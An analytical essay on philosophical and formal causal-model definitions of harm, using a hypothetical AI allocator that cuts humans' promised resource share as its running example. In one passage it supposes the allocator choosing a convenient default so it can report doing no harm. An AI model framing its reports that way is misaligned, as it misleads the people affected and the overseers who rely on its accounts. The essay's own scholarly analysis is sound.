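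Unruh accepts that the drop harms Cesar but denies that the pill does. The pill caused the rise, but other processes caused the fall, just as a painkiller doesn't cause the headache that returns when it wears off. Unruh contrasts this with a second story, in which Cesar was going to rise from 0 to 10 and stay there, but a pill brought him down to 1. His levels are the same in both stories, yet only the second pill harms him. So if a temporary payment raised humans to 800 units, the payment didn't harm them when it ran out. But if they held 800 securely and the allocator cut this to 500, the cut harmed them by 300 units.

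Carlson and colleagues also object that this view makes long drops look too serious. Unruh had suggested, as a first approximation, measuring a harm by multiplying the size of the drop by how long it lasts. Suppose humans spend one year at 800 units and the next thirty at 500. The peak year gives them 700 units more than their original 100, but the drop that follows counts as a harm of 9,000, which is 300 units times thirty years. Refusing the payment for this reason would be absurd, since humans would have more than 100 units every year.

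Unruh replies that the right date depends on the decision. Usually it is the moment just before someone enters the harmed state, but Cesar, deciding whether to take the pill, should compare his later life with his life at 0. By the same rule, we should judge the temporary payment from year 0 and a later cut from year 20. This is sensible, but it means the record of holdings doesn't settle the date by itself. An allocator could describe the fall to 500 as the last stage of a thirty-year programme that began at 100 units, while its critics described it as a separate decision made at 800. The two sides would need to agree on where one decision ended and the next began before they could agree on whether humans had lost anything.

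The account also implies that a luckier population can suffer harm when a less lucky one does not. A population that goes from 100 units to 500 and stays there never suffers a temporal harm, but one that spends ten years at 800 before falling to 500 does, even if it never has less than the first population.

### Badly off, whatever came before

On the non-comparative account, harming someone means putting them in a bad state, whatever their earlier state or the alternatives. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman lists such states, including pain, disease, deformity and early death, and holds that an action harms someone if it causes them to be in one. Shiffrin objects that the list is mostly about health, while many harms don't affect people's health. In an earlier paper, which Perry quotes, Shiffrin says that harm typically involves imposing a condition that obstructs a person's efforts to make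 a life that is really hers. Pain qualifies because she simply has to endure it, and a disability qualifies because it limits what she can do.

Shiffrin's main argument is that defining harm by comparison can't explain why preventing harm seems to matter more morally than providing benefits of a similar or even larger size. If harm were just movement down a scale, a billionaire who accidentally lost a thousand dollars would be harmed, and it is hard to see why such a loss would be especially urgent. The urgency is easier to understand if harm means pain, disability or something similar.

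Perry replies that comparisons still matter among people who are badly off. Suppose one patient has severe schizophrenia and another has a mild form. Someone improves the first patient's condition and someone else worsens the second's, until both are equally ill. Perry finds it natural to say that the first has benefited and the second has been harmed.

The non-comparative idea can be applied to resources by setting a threshold. Lukas Meyer, a philosopher who works on justice between generations, holds that an act harms someone if it causes their quality of life to fall below a specified level. If that level is an adequate life, and providing one for all humans takes 80 units, an allocation of 60 harms them and an allocation of 500 doesn't. Human history, the published plan and the total size of the economy don't affect whether an allocation counts as harm.

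### Humans born after the allocation

Non-comparative accounts draw much of their support from the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. Many choices affect which people will exist as well as how well they will live, because anyone's existence depends on a particular conception. In *Harming and Procreating*, Hanser summarizes the argument that a choice doesn't harm someone in a morally relevant sense if their life is worth living and they would not have existed otherwise.

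In Parfit's best-known example, a country chooses a cheap but risky energy policy over a safe one, and several generations later radiation escapes and injures people. By then the policy has affected where people lived, whom they met and when they had children, so none of the victims would have existed under the safe policy. If their lives are worth living, they are no worse off than they would have been without the risky one. The counterfactual account therefore implies that the policy didn't harm them, which most people find very hard to believe.

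The temporal account can handle this case, because the victims were healthy before the leak. It has more trouble with a congenital condition. A teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, describes Jimmy, who has a painful, debilitating and untreatable condition that he could not have been born without. He has never been healthy and could not have been, but on the non-comparative account he is harmed simply because he is in pain.

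The same difficulty arises for humans born after the allocator adopts its 5 percent rule. A rule that changes every human's income will affect who has children together and when. If the allocator had kept the 20 percent plan, the parents of Dana, who was born ten years later, might never have met, or might have had a different child. In either case, Dana wouldn't have existed to receive any of the 2,000 units. As long as her life is worth living, the counterfactual account implies that the rule didn't harm her. The temporal account implies the same if her holdings have never fallen.

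So the complaint about the missing 1,500 units belongs mainly to people who were already alive or conceived when the allocator changed its policy. It would disappear within about a century as those people died, even if the human share stayed at 5 percent forever. We could instead treat humanity as the victim, since it exists under either policy, but we would then need to explain how a group can be harmed when none of its living members is harmed.

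On the non-comparative account, whether the rule harmed Dana doesn't depend on what else could have happened to her. It harmed her if it left her without enough for an adequate life, even though she wouldn't exist without it. But in the standard case humans have 500 units and need 80, so on an equal division Dana has more than six times what she needs. The non-identity problem is a strong reason to care about a minimum for later generations, but it doesn't give them a claim to a particular share above that minimum.

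### Large losses above the threshold

Suppose humans hold 2,000 units and the allocator takes 1,500. They still have far more than the 80 they need, so a simple threshold account implies that losing three quarters of their units didn't harm them.

Shiffrin accepts a small version of this result and holds that the billionaire's loss of a thousand dollars is not a harm. Rabenberg finds this strange and gives the example of a genius who has average intelligence after a brain injury. The genius isn't badly off, but it is hard to deny that the loss was a harm. Unruh adds that losses, unlike missed benefits, generally support claims to compensation. Someone who denies that such losses are harms has to explain the compensation another way.

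Rabenberg also argues that being in a bad state isn't enough for harm. In Rabenberg's example, you have recently lost an arm, and a magician with imperfect skills gives you a new one that hurts when you raise it and often falls asleep. The magician has caused the bad state you are now in, but has plainly not harmed you. Harman replies to some cases of this kind that the helper only keeps someone out of a worse state. Rabenberg answers that having a mediocre arm is a new state, which the magician brought about. Similarly, if an allocator raised humans from 20 units to 60, they would still be short of the 80 they need, but it would be perverse to say that the payment had harmed them.

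A defender of thresholds could use several instead of one. Shiffrin notes that a single threshold for overall welfare wrongly implies that a billionaire who breaks a leg but remains very well off has not been harmed. Separate thresholds for health, money and other parts of life avoid this problem, and Rabenberg suggests they could also vary with a person's stage of life and projects. But Shiffrin thinks choosing the thresholds reopens the question of what harm is, which the theory was supposed to answer.

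Shiffrin's own account can count some severe losses as harms even when they leave a person above any minimum. A loss can harm someone if it leaves her in circumstances that are foreign to her, given how she sees herself and what she has expected from and invested in her present situation. People who had built careers, homes and families around a 2,000-unit income might well suffer harm if it fell to 500. The account gives less support for a claim of harm in the standard case, where humans never had 2,000 units and 500 is more than they have ever had.

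A comparative account of harm can also explain the appeal of thresholds. Northcott quotes Hanser's argument about two people who suffer equal declines in well-being, one of whom remains well off while the other falls below an important threshold. It seems better to impose the decline on the first person, so the size of the drop can't be all that matters. Northcott replies that the example probably seems convincing because we are thinking of something like money. Losing 300 units out of 800 reduces well-being less than losing 300 out of 350, and a good measure of well-being would already include that difference.

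### Lost goods and combined accounts

Hanser treats harm as an event rather than a state. In the basic kind of harm, someone loses some of a basic good, such as vision or intelligence. Basic goods are, roughly, those that make it possible to achieve many different parts of a reasonably happy life. In a derivative kind of harm, someone is prevented from gaining some of a basic good, and Hanser builds further kinds by adding more preventions. On this view, someone who blinds you and someone who steals the medicine that would have restored your sight both harm you.

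This makes Hanser's account more favourable to humans in the standard case. Blocking the plan is a derivative harm if wealth is a basic good, or if the missing 1,500 units would have brought humans better health or longer education. It is doubtful that wealth is a basic good, since Hanser's examples are abilities, but wealth does make many different lives possible. As on the counterfactual account, it must also be true that the plan would have gone ahead if it had not been blocked.

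Rabenberg thinks Hanser's account counts too many harms. In one example, a friend can give you a pill that turns you into a Chicago Cubs player or one that turns you into a St Louis Cardinals player. Either would improve your life in every respect, but becoming a Cardinal would improve it far more. You ask for the Cubs pill and get it. The friend has prevented a larger benefit, but it seems wrong to say he has harmed you. An allocator that gives humans 500 units when it could have given them 2,000 is much like this friend, except for the important difference that you asked for the smaller benefit and humans did not. Rabenberg argues that consent isn't what matters, since Bob would suffer harm even if he prolonged his cold by turning up the heating himself.

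Unruh's hybrid account combines the temporal and non-comparative accounts. On this account, a person suffers harm if and only if their welfare is below a neutral level (ill-being) or lower than before. The first condition covers Jimmy and the second covers the genius. Unruh argues that the two belong together because in both cases something adversely affects the person's actual welfare. Someone who only misses a benefit is worse off than they could have been, but their actual welfare is not adversely affected.

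The two conditions use different baselines, so Unruh warns against adding up their results. Suppose Ann's welfare has fallen from 15 to 5, while Bob's has always been −5. Subtracting Ann's loss of 10 from her remaining 5 would imply that she is as badly off as Bob, which is clearly wrong.

On the hybrid account, the 5 percent rule does humans no harm in the standard case, because they have more than before and more than they need. Unruh likewise holds that a man isn't harmed when someone stops him from buying a lottery ticket that would have won, though stopping him may well be wrong. Unruh is less definite about a potion that would have made Dora a better athlete if a second potion hadn't neutralized it. If her talent for future excellence already made her life better, losing it was a harm, and otherwise it wasn't. A firm plan to give humans 2,000 units also raises the question of whether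 a secure prospect is already part of a good life.

In the 2024 paper, Unruh also explains why people often describe missed benefits as harms. If Celia intercepts a birthday present that Ann has sent to Bob, we may feel that the present was already morally Bob's, so keeping it was much like taking it from him. On this explanation, the complaint about the plan would depend on whether humans were entitled to the 2,000 units.

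Unruh describes Meyer's disjunctive notion of harm as roughly combining a qualified causal account of harming with the counterfactual account, so an act can harm people by meeting either one. If we take Meyer's threshold notion as the causal part, the 500 units are above the threshold, but dropping the plan still harms people who would otherwise have received more. Dana has only the threshold's protection.

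### What a complaint about the share needs

The accounts agree more about the standard case than one would expect from their definitions. On most of them, the case involves harm only if we add some fact beyond those about holdings.

| Account | Humans go from 100 to 500 after a promise of 2,000 | Humans go from 2,000 to 500 and need 80 | What could make a smaller share harmful while holdings rise |
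|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | No harm | Harm | A decline in something other than holdings |
| Temporal, with Rabenberg's addition | No harm | Harm | The same, or a blocked gain that leaves humans poorly off |
| Non-comparative, with a fixed threshold | No harm | No harm | A threshold that rises above 500 as the economy grows |
| Hanser's | Harm if the plan would have brought humans basic goods | Harm if humans lose basic goods | A blocked gain in basic goods |
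| Unruh's hybrid | No harm | Harm | A lost prospect that was already part of human well-being, or a decline in something other than holdings |
| Meyer's disjunctive | Harm if humans would otherwise have received more | Harm if humans would otherwise have kept more | Evidence that the larger share was on its way |

There is some reason to let the threshold rise, because the same condition can be disabling in one society and not in another. Shiffrin's example is deafness on nineteenth-century Martha's Vineyard, where both hearing and deaf people widely used sign language. Being deaf there may have been no harm, or a much smaller one than where almost nobody signs. Similarly, 80 units might pay for an adequate life in an economy of 100 but leave people unable to take part in an economy of 10,000. But a falling share doesn't establish that the cost of taking part has risen above 500 units, so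 that would need separate evidence.

The most promising addition to the temporal account is the idea that losing an option is a harm. Perry argues that different interests don't add up to a single total, so a gain in wealth needn't cancel a loss of autonomy. In another of Feinberg's examples, kidnappers keep a model from entering a beauty contest in which she would have won a million dollars. Feinberg says that she is no worse off than before. Perry replies that the kidnappers took away her option of entering, which is a harm even before we consider the prize. He is less sure that she is harmed if the organizers cancel the contest for everyone. Humans who could once compete for land or public office, and are now excluded while digital minds compete for them, are closer to the kidnapped model. They have lost an option they used to have, even if they are five times richer.

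## Default outcomes in formal definitions of harm

Engineers who want an automated system to avoid harming people have to write the baseline into the program, whereas philosophers can leave it partly to the reader's judgement. In 2022 two research teams published definitions of harm meant for this use. Both definitions use a default as the point of comparison, but the teams disagree about whether it should be an action or a level of well-being.

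### Causal models

Both definitions use causal models, which describe a situation with variables and equations. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as whether the allocator keeps its plan or how many units humans hold. An equation determines the value of one variable from the values of others. In a simple model of the standard case, K is 1 if the allocator keeps the plan and 0 if it drops the plan. The equation for human holdings gives 2,000 when K is 1 and 500 when K is 0. Some variables, such as how fast the economy grows, get their values from outside the model. These values make up the context, and together with the equations they determine the values of all the other variables.

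An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. To find out what would have happened if the allocator had kept the plan, we replace the equation for K with K = 1 and recalculate the other variables. We no longer have to search for the closest possible world, but someone still has to choose the variables and equations. If a court would have struck down the plan, a model with no variable for the court gives the wrong answer.

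### Harm compared with a default action

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both treatments leave 80 percent of patients alive, yet doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. Richens and colleagues explain this preference by comparing each patient's outcome with what would have happened without treatment. Treatment 1 harms nobody, because the patients who die after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10 percent of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered untreated.

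On their definition, the harm of an action is how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken the default action, or zero if the person would have been no better off. Benefit is how much better off the person is than they would have been under the default, or zero if they are no better off. They measure how well off a person is by utility, a number for how good an outcome is for that person. When the outcome is uncertain, they average over the possibilities. They prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default.

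An agent that only maximizes expected utility will accept any amount of harm in return for a slightly larger benefit. Richens and colleagues therefore propose a harm-averse objective, which is expected utility minus λ times expected harm, where λ is the agent's harm aversion. With λ at 1, the agent accepts a unit of harm only in return for at least two units of benefit. They tested the objective on a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, with a zero dose as the default. A dose somewhat lower than the most effective one cut expected harm by 90 percent and reduced the treatment effect by only 2 percent.

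The choice of default can change what a harm-averse agent does. Suppose utility equals holdings, λ is 1, and an allocator can either give humans 500 units for certain or toss a coin that gives them 1,000 or 100. The coin toss has an expected value of 550.

| What humans get under the default action | Score of a certain 500 | Score of the coin toss | Choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 50 | 500 | 550 | Coin toss |
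| 500 | 500 | 350 | Certain 500 |
| 2,000 | −1,000 | −900 | Coin toss |

Harm aversion makes this allocator cautious only in the middle row, where a bad toss would leave humans below the default and a good one would leave them above it. No result counts as harm in the first row and every result does in the last, so harm aversion gives the allocator no reason to avoid the gamble in either.

Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default action. They treat the choice as part of the question, just as a question about whether a drug works must specify what the drug is compared with. Sometimes the choice is easy. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies a version of their definition to software that advises human experts, and takes the expert's unaided prediction as the default. The software can then do harm only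 when the expert would have been right without it.

### Harm below a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility, d, which need not be the result of any particular action. Their definition first asks whether an act caused an outcome. Doing one thing rather than another caused one outcome rather than another if three conditions hold:

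- AC1: The act and the outcome both actually happened.
- AC2: The alternative act would have led to the other outcome, if necessary while we hold some further variables at the values they actually had.
- AC3: The cause contains nothing superfluous. "The allocator dropped the plan and repainted its offices" fails this condition, because dropping the plan is enough.

If we hold no variables fixed, AC2 is the test of whether the outcome would have happened but for the act. Holding some variables fixed matters when a second cause would have produced the same loss, as when a man dies of a heart attack just before a cannonball would have killed him.

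An act then harms a person if it meets H1 and H2, and strictly harms them if it also meets H3:

- H1: The person's actual utility is below d.
- H2: The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.
- H3: The actual outcome is no better for the person than what would really have followed from that alternative, with nothing held fixed.

H3 matters in only a few cases, such as that of a self-driving car that injures its passenger to avoid a worse crash.

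H2 allows a comparison with any alternative in the model, whereas the counterfactual account compares the act only with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, and would otherwise have sprayed both. The counterfactual account implies that he did Batman no harm, but Beckers and colleagues' definition counts this as harm because he could have left Batman alone. H1 prevents such comparisons from making a gift count as a harm just because it could have been larger. If d is 2,000, an allocator that gives humans 2,000 units doesn't harm them, even if it could have given them 2,100.

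H1 also answers the case of Batman's golf clubs. Keeping the clubs meets H2, since Robin would have been better off with them. But Beckers and colleagues set d at Robin's utility without the clubs, because nothing in the story suggests that he is entitled to expect any. His utility is not below d, so Batman hasn't harmed him. They then change the story so that Batman is a professional golfer, Robin has been his reliable caddy for years, and Batman has bought him clubs at the start of every past season. Now it is plausible to set d at Robin's utility with the clubs, in which case Batman harms him by keeping them.

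Another example is a customer who decides not to tip a waiter. In the United States, waiters depend on tips for much of their income and almost always get them, so a reasonable value for the default d includes the tip, and the customer harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, d doesn't include one, and there is no harm. The customer's options and the money the waiter misses are the same in both places, so the difference in harm comes only from d.

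### Measuring the harm

In a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), which the team has since extended, the amount of harm is:

harm = max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

Here u(o) is the utility of the actual outcome and u(o′) is the utility of the outcome under an alternative. If several alternatives meet the causal conditions, we use the one that gives the largest result. Taking the smaller of d and u(o′) means nobody does harm by failing to provide what was impossible or to be more generous than the default.

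Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-dollar restaurant bill, on which the customary tip is 20 dollars. Alice has only 5 dollars in cash, and the restaurant doesn't accept tips by card. If she leaves all 5, she does the waiter no harm. If she leaves 1, she harms the waiter by the equivalent of 4 dollars, not 19. If she had 30 dollars instead, any tip of 20 or more would be harmless.

The formula gives these results for the standard case if utility equals holdings:

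| Default d | Best available alternative | Harm of giving humans 500 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | 700 |
| 2,000 | 50 | 0 |
| 150 | 2,000 | 0 |

The allocator can therefore defend itself by arguing either that humans' default was low or that, even if the default was high, it had nothing better to offer.

The formula also avoids Carlson's objection that a harmful option can be better than a beneficial one. If d and the best alternative are both 2,000 units, giving humans 50 units harms them by 1,950, while giving them 500 harms them by 1,500. If d and the available options stay the same, a better outcome never counts as more harmful than a worse one.

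Beckers and colleagues also drop the usual assumption that benefit is simply the opposite of harm, and replace the single default with an interval from d_h to d_b. Utility below d_h is a harm, utility above d_b is a benefit, and anything in between is neither. For example, if guests at a child's birthday party are expected to spend 15 to 20 dollars on a present, a cheaper present harms the child, a more expensive one benefits the child, and an 18-dollar one does neither. Similarly, if d_h were 150 units and d_b were 2,000, giving humans 500 units would neither harm nor benefit them.

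### The dispute over default actions

Beckers and colleagues think it is a mistake to use no treatment as the default in the two-treatment example. Under that default, a doctor who treats nobody does no harm, so a doctor who wanted only to minimize harm would let half of all patients die rather than use treatment 2, which saves 80 percent. This is a good objection to minimizing harm alone, but a weaker one to the objective that Richens and colleagues propose. If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, treatment 2 scores 0.8 minus 0.1λ, and no treatment scores 0.5. The doctor would prefer no treatment to treatment 2 only if λ were above 3, which means giving harm more than four times the weight of benefit.

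Beckers and colleagues set the default utility d at the utility of being cured and compare all three options. On their analysis, treatment 1 harms 16 percent of patients, because 20 percent die after it and treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of those. Treatment 2 harms all 20 percent whom it kills, including those who would have died of the disease anyway. Richens and colleagues object that this compares each patient's treatment with the best option for that patient. Medical researchers normally measure a drug's harms against a placebo, and by that standard treatment 1 harms nobody.

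The teams also disagree about a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and gives a patient a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. Beckers and colleagues argue that following the guidelines is the obvious default action, which would imply, absurdly, that the doctor didn't harm the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that no action is harmful compared with itself, and that someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient wants a comparison with not taking it. The reply works, but it makes the answer depend on which comparison the questioner had in mind.

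In Richens and colleagues' own counterexample, Alice has no obligation to give Bob her golf clubs, and she keeps them. She doesn't know that Eve plans to rob Bob and wouldn't dare if he were holding a club. Eve robs him. To count the robbery as a harm, we must set the default d above Bob's utility after being robbed. But then Alice's decision also counts as a harm, because it left Bob below d when giving him the clubs would have left him better off. The same d applies to everyone's acts, although Alice and Eve owed Bob different things. Beckers and colleagues allow d to vary with the context, but this doesn't help, because both women acted in the same context.

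In a related example, Alice steals money from Bob, who had one dollar, and Eve then gives him the same amount. Bob ends up where he started, so if d is one dollar, H1 implies that the theft did him no harm. Similarly, if an allocator seizes 300 units from humans but growth elsewhere still leaves them with 500, the seizure is harmless under H1 when d is 150. Richens and colleagues can count Alice's theft as harmful by leaving out the part of its effect that runs through Eve's response. But someone has to decide which effects to leave out, and Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom.

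#### When the default moves

A default action can also change over time, as when each new policy becomes the standard for judging the next. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that with three options, each change can help at least as many people as it harms and still leave most people worse off than under the original default. In their invented tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics meet this standard when compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics meet it when compared with strong ones. Yet at least two thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics.

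Most humans could end up worse off after a series of reforms that each benefit most of them. Suppose three equally large groups hold 600 units of resources each. A first reform changes their holdings to 610, 610 and 400, and a second changes them to 620, 410 and 410. Each reform makes two groups better off and one worse off, but after both, two of the three groups have far less than they started with.

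The problem arises from counting winners and losers without considering how much they win or lose. Richens and colleagues' objective counts the amounts, so it would reject the first reform, which does 200 units of harm for 20 of benefit. As long as λ isn't negative, their objective approves a change only if it raises expected utility, so a series of approved changes can never end with lower expected utility than it started with. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utilities directly, with no separate term for harm. They acknowledge that the ranking then depends on the choice of utilities, which could put their three treatments in any order.

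Even when everyone accepts the default, the amount of harm may be unknown, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, discuss a trial in which 49 percent of treated patients and 21 percent of untreated patients recovered. These results are consistent with a treatment that harms nobody and with one that harms 21 percent of patients and helps 49 percent. A doctor with a λ of 2 should treat only if the treatment harms fewer than 14 percent, so the trial results alone don't determine whether to treat. Watson and Beckers show how further data and assumptions can narrow the range of possible harm enough to decide. Critics of this approach still object on ethical grounds to using no treatment as the default, an objection Watson and Beckers set aside.

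### Is dependence on the default a feature?

Beckers and colleagues accept that people will disagree about d, and regard this as a feature of their definition. For example, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by euthanizing them may have different defaults in mind. This is a fair description of many disputes, and the definition helps by separating disagreements about d from disagreements about causes or available options. But it doesn't help anyone decide who is right. In the golf clubs case, the verdict comes from the judgement that Robin isn't entitled to expect the clubs. Someone who thought he was could use the same formula to reach the opposite verdict.

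In another of their examples, a patient can stay on a medication that keeps them stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have surgery that will probably cure them but might kill them. If the default d is full health, minimizing expected harm favours surgery whenever the risk of death is below one half. Beckers and colleagues think 0.5 is a reasonable default if the patient has been on the medication for years and is used to it. With that default, minimizing harm favours the medication. By the same reasoning, once humans were used to 500 units, an allocator could set d at 500 and report that it was doing no harm. Causal modelling can't show whether getting used to something should lower a person's default, or whether custom, forecasts or entitlements should set it.

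If the allocator could have given humans 2,000 units, the harm is zero for any default d up to 500, then rises by one unit for each additional unit of d until the harm reaches 1,500. Anyone who says the 5 percent rule harmed humans therefore has to defend a default above 500. Of the figures in the standard case, only the 2,000 units in the published plan are high enough.

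## Losses that would have happened anyway

Even an allocator that accepts a default of 2,000 units can say that its cut did not harm humans, because someone else would have made the same cut. Arms dealers make this excuse when they say a rival would have filled the order. If the excuse is sound, people can lose most of what they have without anyone harming them.

The excuse that a loss would have happened anyway can arise in two ways. In overdetermination, two events each suffice for the loss and both bring it about. *A new principle of plural harm* (Jedenheim Edling, 2021) discusses Derek Parfit's example of two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. In preemption, one event causes the loss before the other can. *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* (Petersson, 2018) gives an example in which X poisons a victim, but Y kills the victim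 before the poison can.

Bradley's Heart Attack case is a standard example of preemption. Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Without the heart attack, he would have died moments later anyway, so the counterfactual account implies that it did him little or no overall harm. As Hanna reports, Bradley objects that the cannonball seems irrelevant to whether the heart attack harmed Batman. The cannonball can't have killed him either, since he was already dead. So Batman has lost the rest of his life, yet under the counterfactual account, no event harmed him.

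### The rival allocator

Suppose the published plan has taken effect and humans receive 2,000 units a year. On Monday, allocator A cuts this to 500. Allocator B, which has had no contact with A, signed an order the week before to make the same cut on Tuesday. By Tuesday, humans already receive only 500 units, so B's order has no effect.

Without A's cut, humans would still have had only 500 units a year from Tuesday onwards, and B's order made no difference to what they have now. A's cut deprived them of one day at the higher rate, a loss of about 4 units (1,500 divided by 365). On the counterfactual account, A therefore harmed humans by about 4 units and B didn't harm them at all, although they have lost 1,500 units a year.

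The temporal account avoids this problem because A's cut left humans with less than before. But it doesn't help if the plan was due to start next month and A cancelled it a day before B would have. Critics who use the counterfactual account to condemn the cancellation need a version that handles preemption.

LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarizes a paper by Adam Wingårdh, who thinks objections from special cases have limited force. Flaming cannonballs are rare, but rival claimants to the same resources are common, and any allocator with competitors can argue that they would have taken the resources anyway.

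### Harm in one respect

Klocksiem replies that the heart attack is a pro tanto harm but not an overall one, and Hanna agrees, unless it hurts more than the cannonball would have. Bradley once proposed that an event is a pro tanto harm if it is bad in itself for someone, brings about something bad in itself, or prevents something good in itself. The heart attack is presumably painful, so it meets the second condition. Bradley concedes that Klocksiem and Hanna's view has some plausibility. If Batman knew he was about to die either way, he probably wouldn't care which of the two killed him, and probably shouldn't.

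A budget cut is a harder case because it can be painless. It is closer to another of Hanna's examples, in which one event kills someone instantly and painlessly, and a second would have done the same moments later. The killing seems to be a pro tanto harm, but it prevents nothing good, since the second event would have prevented the same goods. Hanna therefore suggests that an event is also a pro tanto harm if it belongs to a group of events that together meet one of the other three conditions. Likewise, A's cut is bad because of what humans can no longer have, and B would have deprived them of nearly all of that. The reply therefore works for budget cuts only if there is a good account of how events harm people as a group.

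Even with that condition, the reply gives humans a weak complaint against A. Hanna's example of pro tanto harm is invasive surgery that saves a patient's life. The invasiveness is a reason to use a gentler treatment if one works as well. But A had no gentler option if it could only cut the human share on Monday or let B cut it on Tuesday.

### Harm by several acts together

Parfit proposes that the two shooters harm the victim together, because the victim would have lived if both had acted differently. The same is true of the group containing the two shooters and Fred Astaire, who is dancing nearby, so Parfit counts only the smallest group of which it is true. Feit turned this into the principle that several events harm someone together if they are the smallest group such that the person would have been better off had none of them occurred. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural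 harm*, compare harming together to the way pearls can form a circle although no single pearl does.

A's cut and B's order are such a group. If neither had occurred, humans would still have 2,000 units a year, but preventing only one of them would have gained humans a day at most. So together they harm humans by 1,500 units a year.

Sometimes no single group is the smallest. In a case that Jedenheim Edling adapts from Norcross, a hundred miners die if two or more people stand on a platform, and three people stand on it. Similarly, suppose a cut needs two votes on a committee of three, and all three members vote for it. Any two votes are enough, so three pairs tie for smallest. Feit counts both the tied pairs and the larger group that contains them as harmful, so the three votes together harm humans.

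Carlson and colleagues argue that this solution leads to a contradiction. A man with a terrible headache takes two painkillers. Either pill alone would have cured him without side effects, but the two together also give him heartburn. He would have been better off taking only one, whichever it was, so each pill harms him. Feit's principle then implies that the two pills together harm him. But he would have been worse off with neither pill, and no worse off with only one, so on the matching definition of benefit the two pills together also benefit him. The same events can't both harm and benefit someone overall. Jedenheim Edling proposes a different principle of plural harm, but Carlson and colleagues show that it has the same result.

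A defender could go back to the simpler principle and stop counting the larger groups. But suppose two people inject a man with different substances, each harmless alone and deadly in combination. He would have lived if either injection had not occurred, so each injection is a smallest group by itself and the pair is not. The simpler principle then implies that each injection harms him but the two together don't, which seems backwards.

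Those objections are to the general definition, and a better one might avoid them. Another of Carlson and colleagues' examples raises a more serious problem for the rival-allocator case. X shoots Z dead, and Y then shoots the body. If X hadn't fired, Y's shot would have killed Z. Y's shot doesn't affect Z's well-being, yet on Feit's principle the two shots together harm Z. Plural harm likewise makes no distinction between A, which took 1,500 units a year from humans, and B, whose order took nothing. That would be right if they had acted at the same moment, but B acted a day after A.

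Plural harm also applies only to events that occurred. If B had signed nothing and would have decided on Tuesday, there would be no order to include in the group. Critics would have to blame an earlier event, such as B's appointment.

Petersson doubts that the group makes any difference. Suppose a journal rejects a paper if either of its two reviewers recommends rejection, and both do. If they had not both recommended rejection, one of them still would have, and the paper's author would be no better off. Likewise, if A's cut and B's order had not both occurred, one of them still would have, and humans would have 500 units. Feit's principle instead compares the actual situation with the more distant possibility in which neither occurs. Petersson concludes that we must give up either plural harm or the idea that harming someone means making a difference to them for the worse, and rejects plural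 harm.

Petersson argues that plural harm appeals to us partly because the word "together" makes us think of accomplices. If A and B had conspired, and each would have backed out without the other, then without A's cut humans would have kept their 2,000 units. The ordinary counterfactual account therefore already implies that A harmed them by 1,500 a year, and the same goes for B. It also implies that two allocators who want to avoid doing harm have a reason not to talk to each other.

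### Comparing the cut with doing nothing

Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, proposes that you harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing to them. This works well when the agent would otherwise have done something worse, but less well when the threat comes from someone else. In the case Rival Gangs, a gangster kills a politician, knowing that a rival gang member will do it if he doesn't. The politician would still have died if the gangster had done nothing, so the account seems to imply that the gangster did not harm him. By the same reasoning, A's cut did humans almost no harm, because B would have made the cut if A had done nothing.

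Immerman grants that this may seem counterintuitive and defends it with a comparison. A passer-by pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a drunk driver, but a car coming the other way kills the pedestrian. The push seems neither to have harmed nor benefited her, and Immerman finds it hard to see why the gangster's case should be different. It would also be strange if killing someone who was about to die did them great harm, while killing them slightly less painfully did them none.

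A could use a similar argument. If it had cut humans to 510 units instead of 500, and B had then left them alone, humans would have had 10 units a year more than under B's order. It sounds odd to say that a cut to 510 benefits humans while a cut to 500 harms them by 1,500. This is a good argument that A's choice mattered little to humans, given what B was going to do, but it leaves the 1,500 units a year they are still missing unexplained.

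To explain such losses, Immerman considers sets of actions. A set is harmful if the people affected would have been better off had none of the agents done anything to them. By this test, A's cut and B's order were harmful as a set. Immerman leaves open whether each act in a harmful set is itself harmful, and how to divide the harm among them, so the humans still don't know whether to complain to A, B or both.

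Immerman thinks it doesn't matter whether the gangster could have saved Paul by calling the police, because not calling them only fails to benefit Paul, and having that option doesn't turn the killing into a harm. On this view, A's cut would be almost harmless even if A could have stopped B with one phone call, which is hard to accept. The phone call seems to matter a great deal on Thieme's question-centered account, which compares an act's outcome with the best and worst outcomes the agent could have brought about. If A could have stopped B, humans could have had 2,000 units and 500 was the worst outcome, so the cut harmed them. If A couldn't, all its options left them with about 500.

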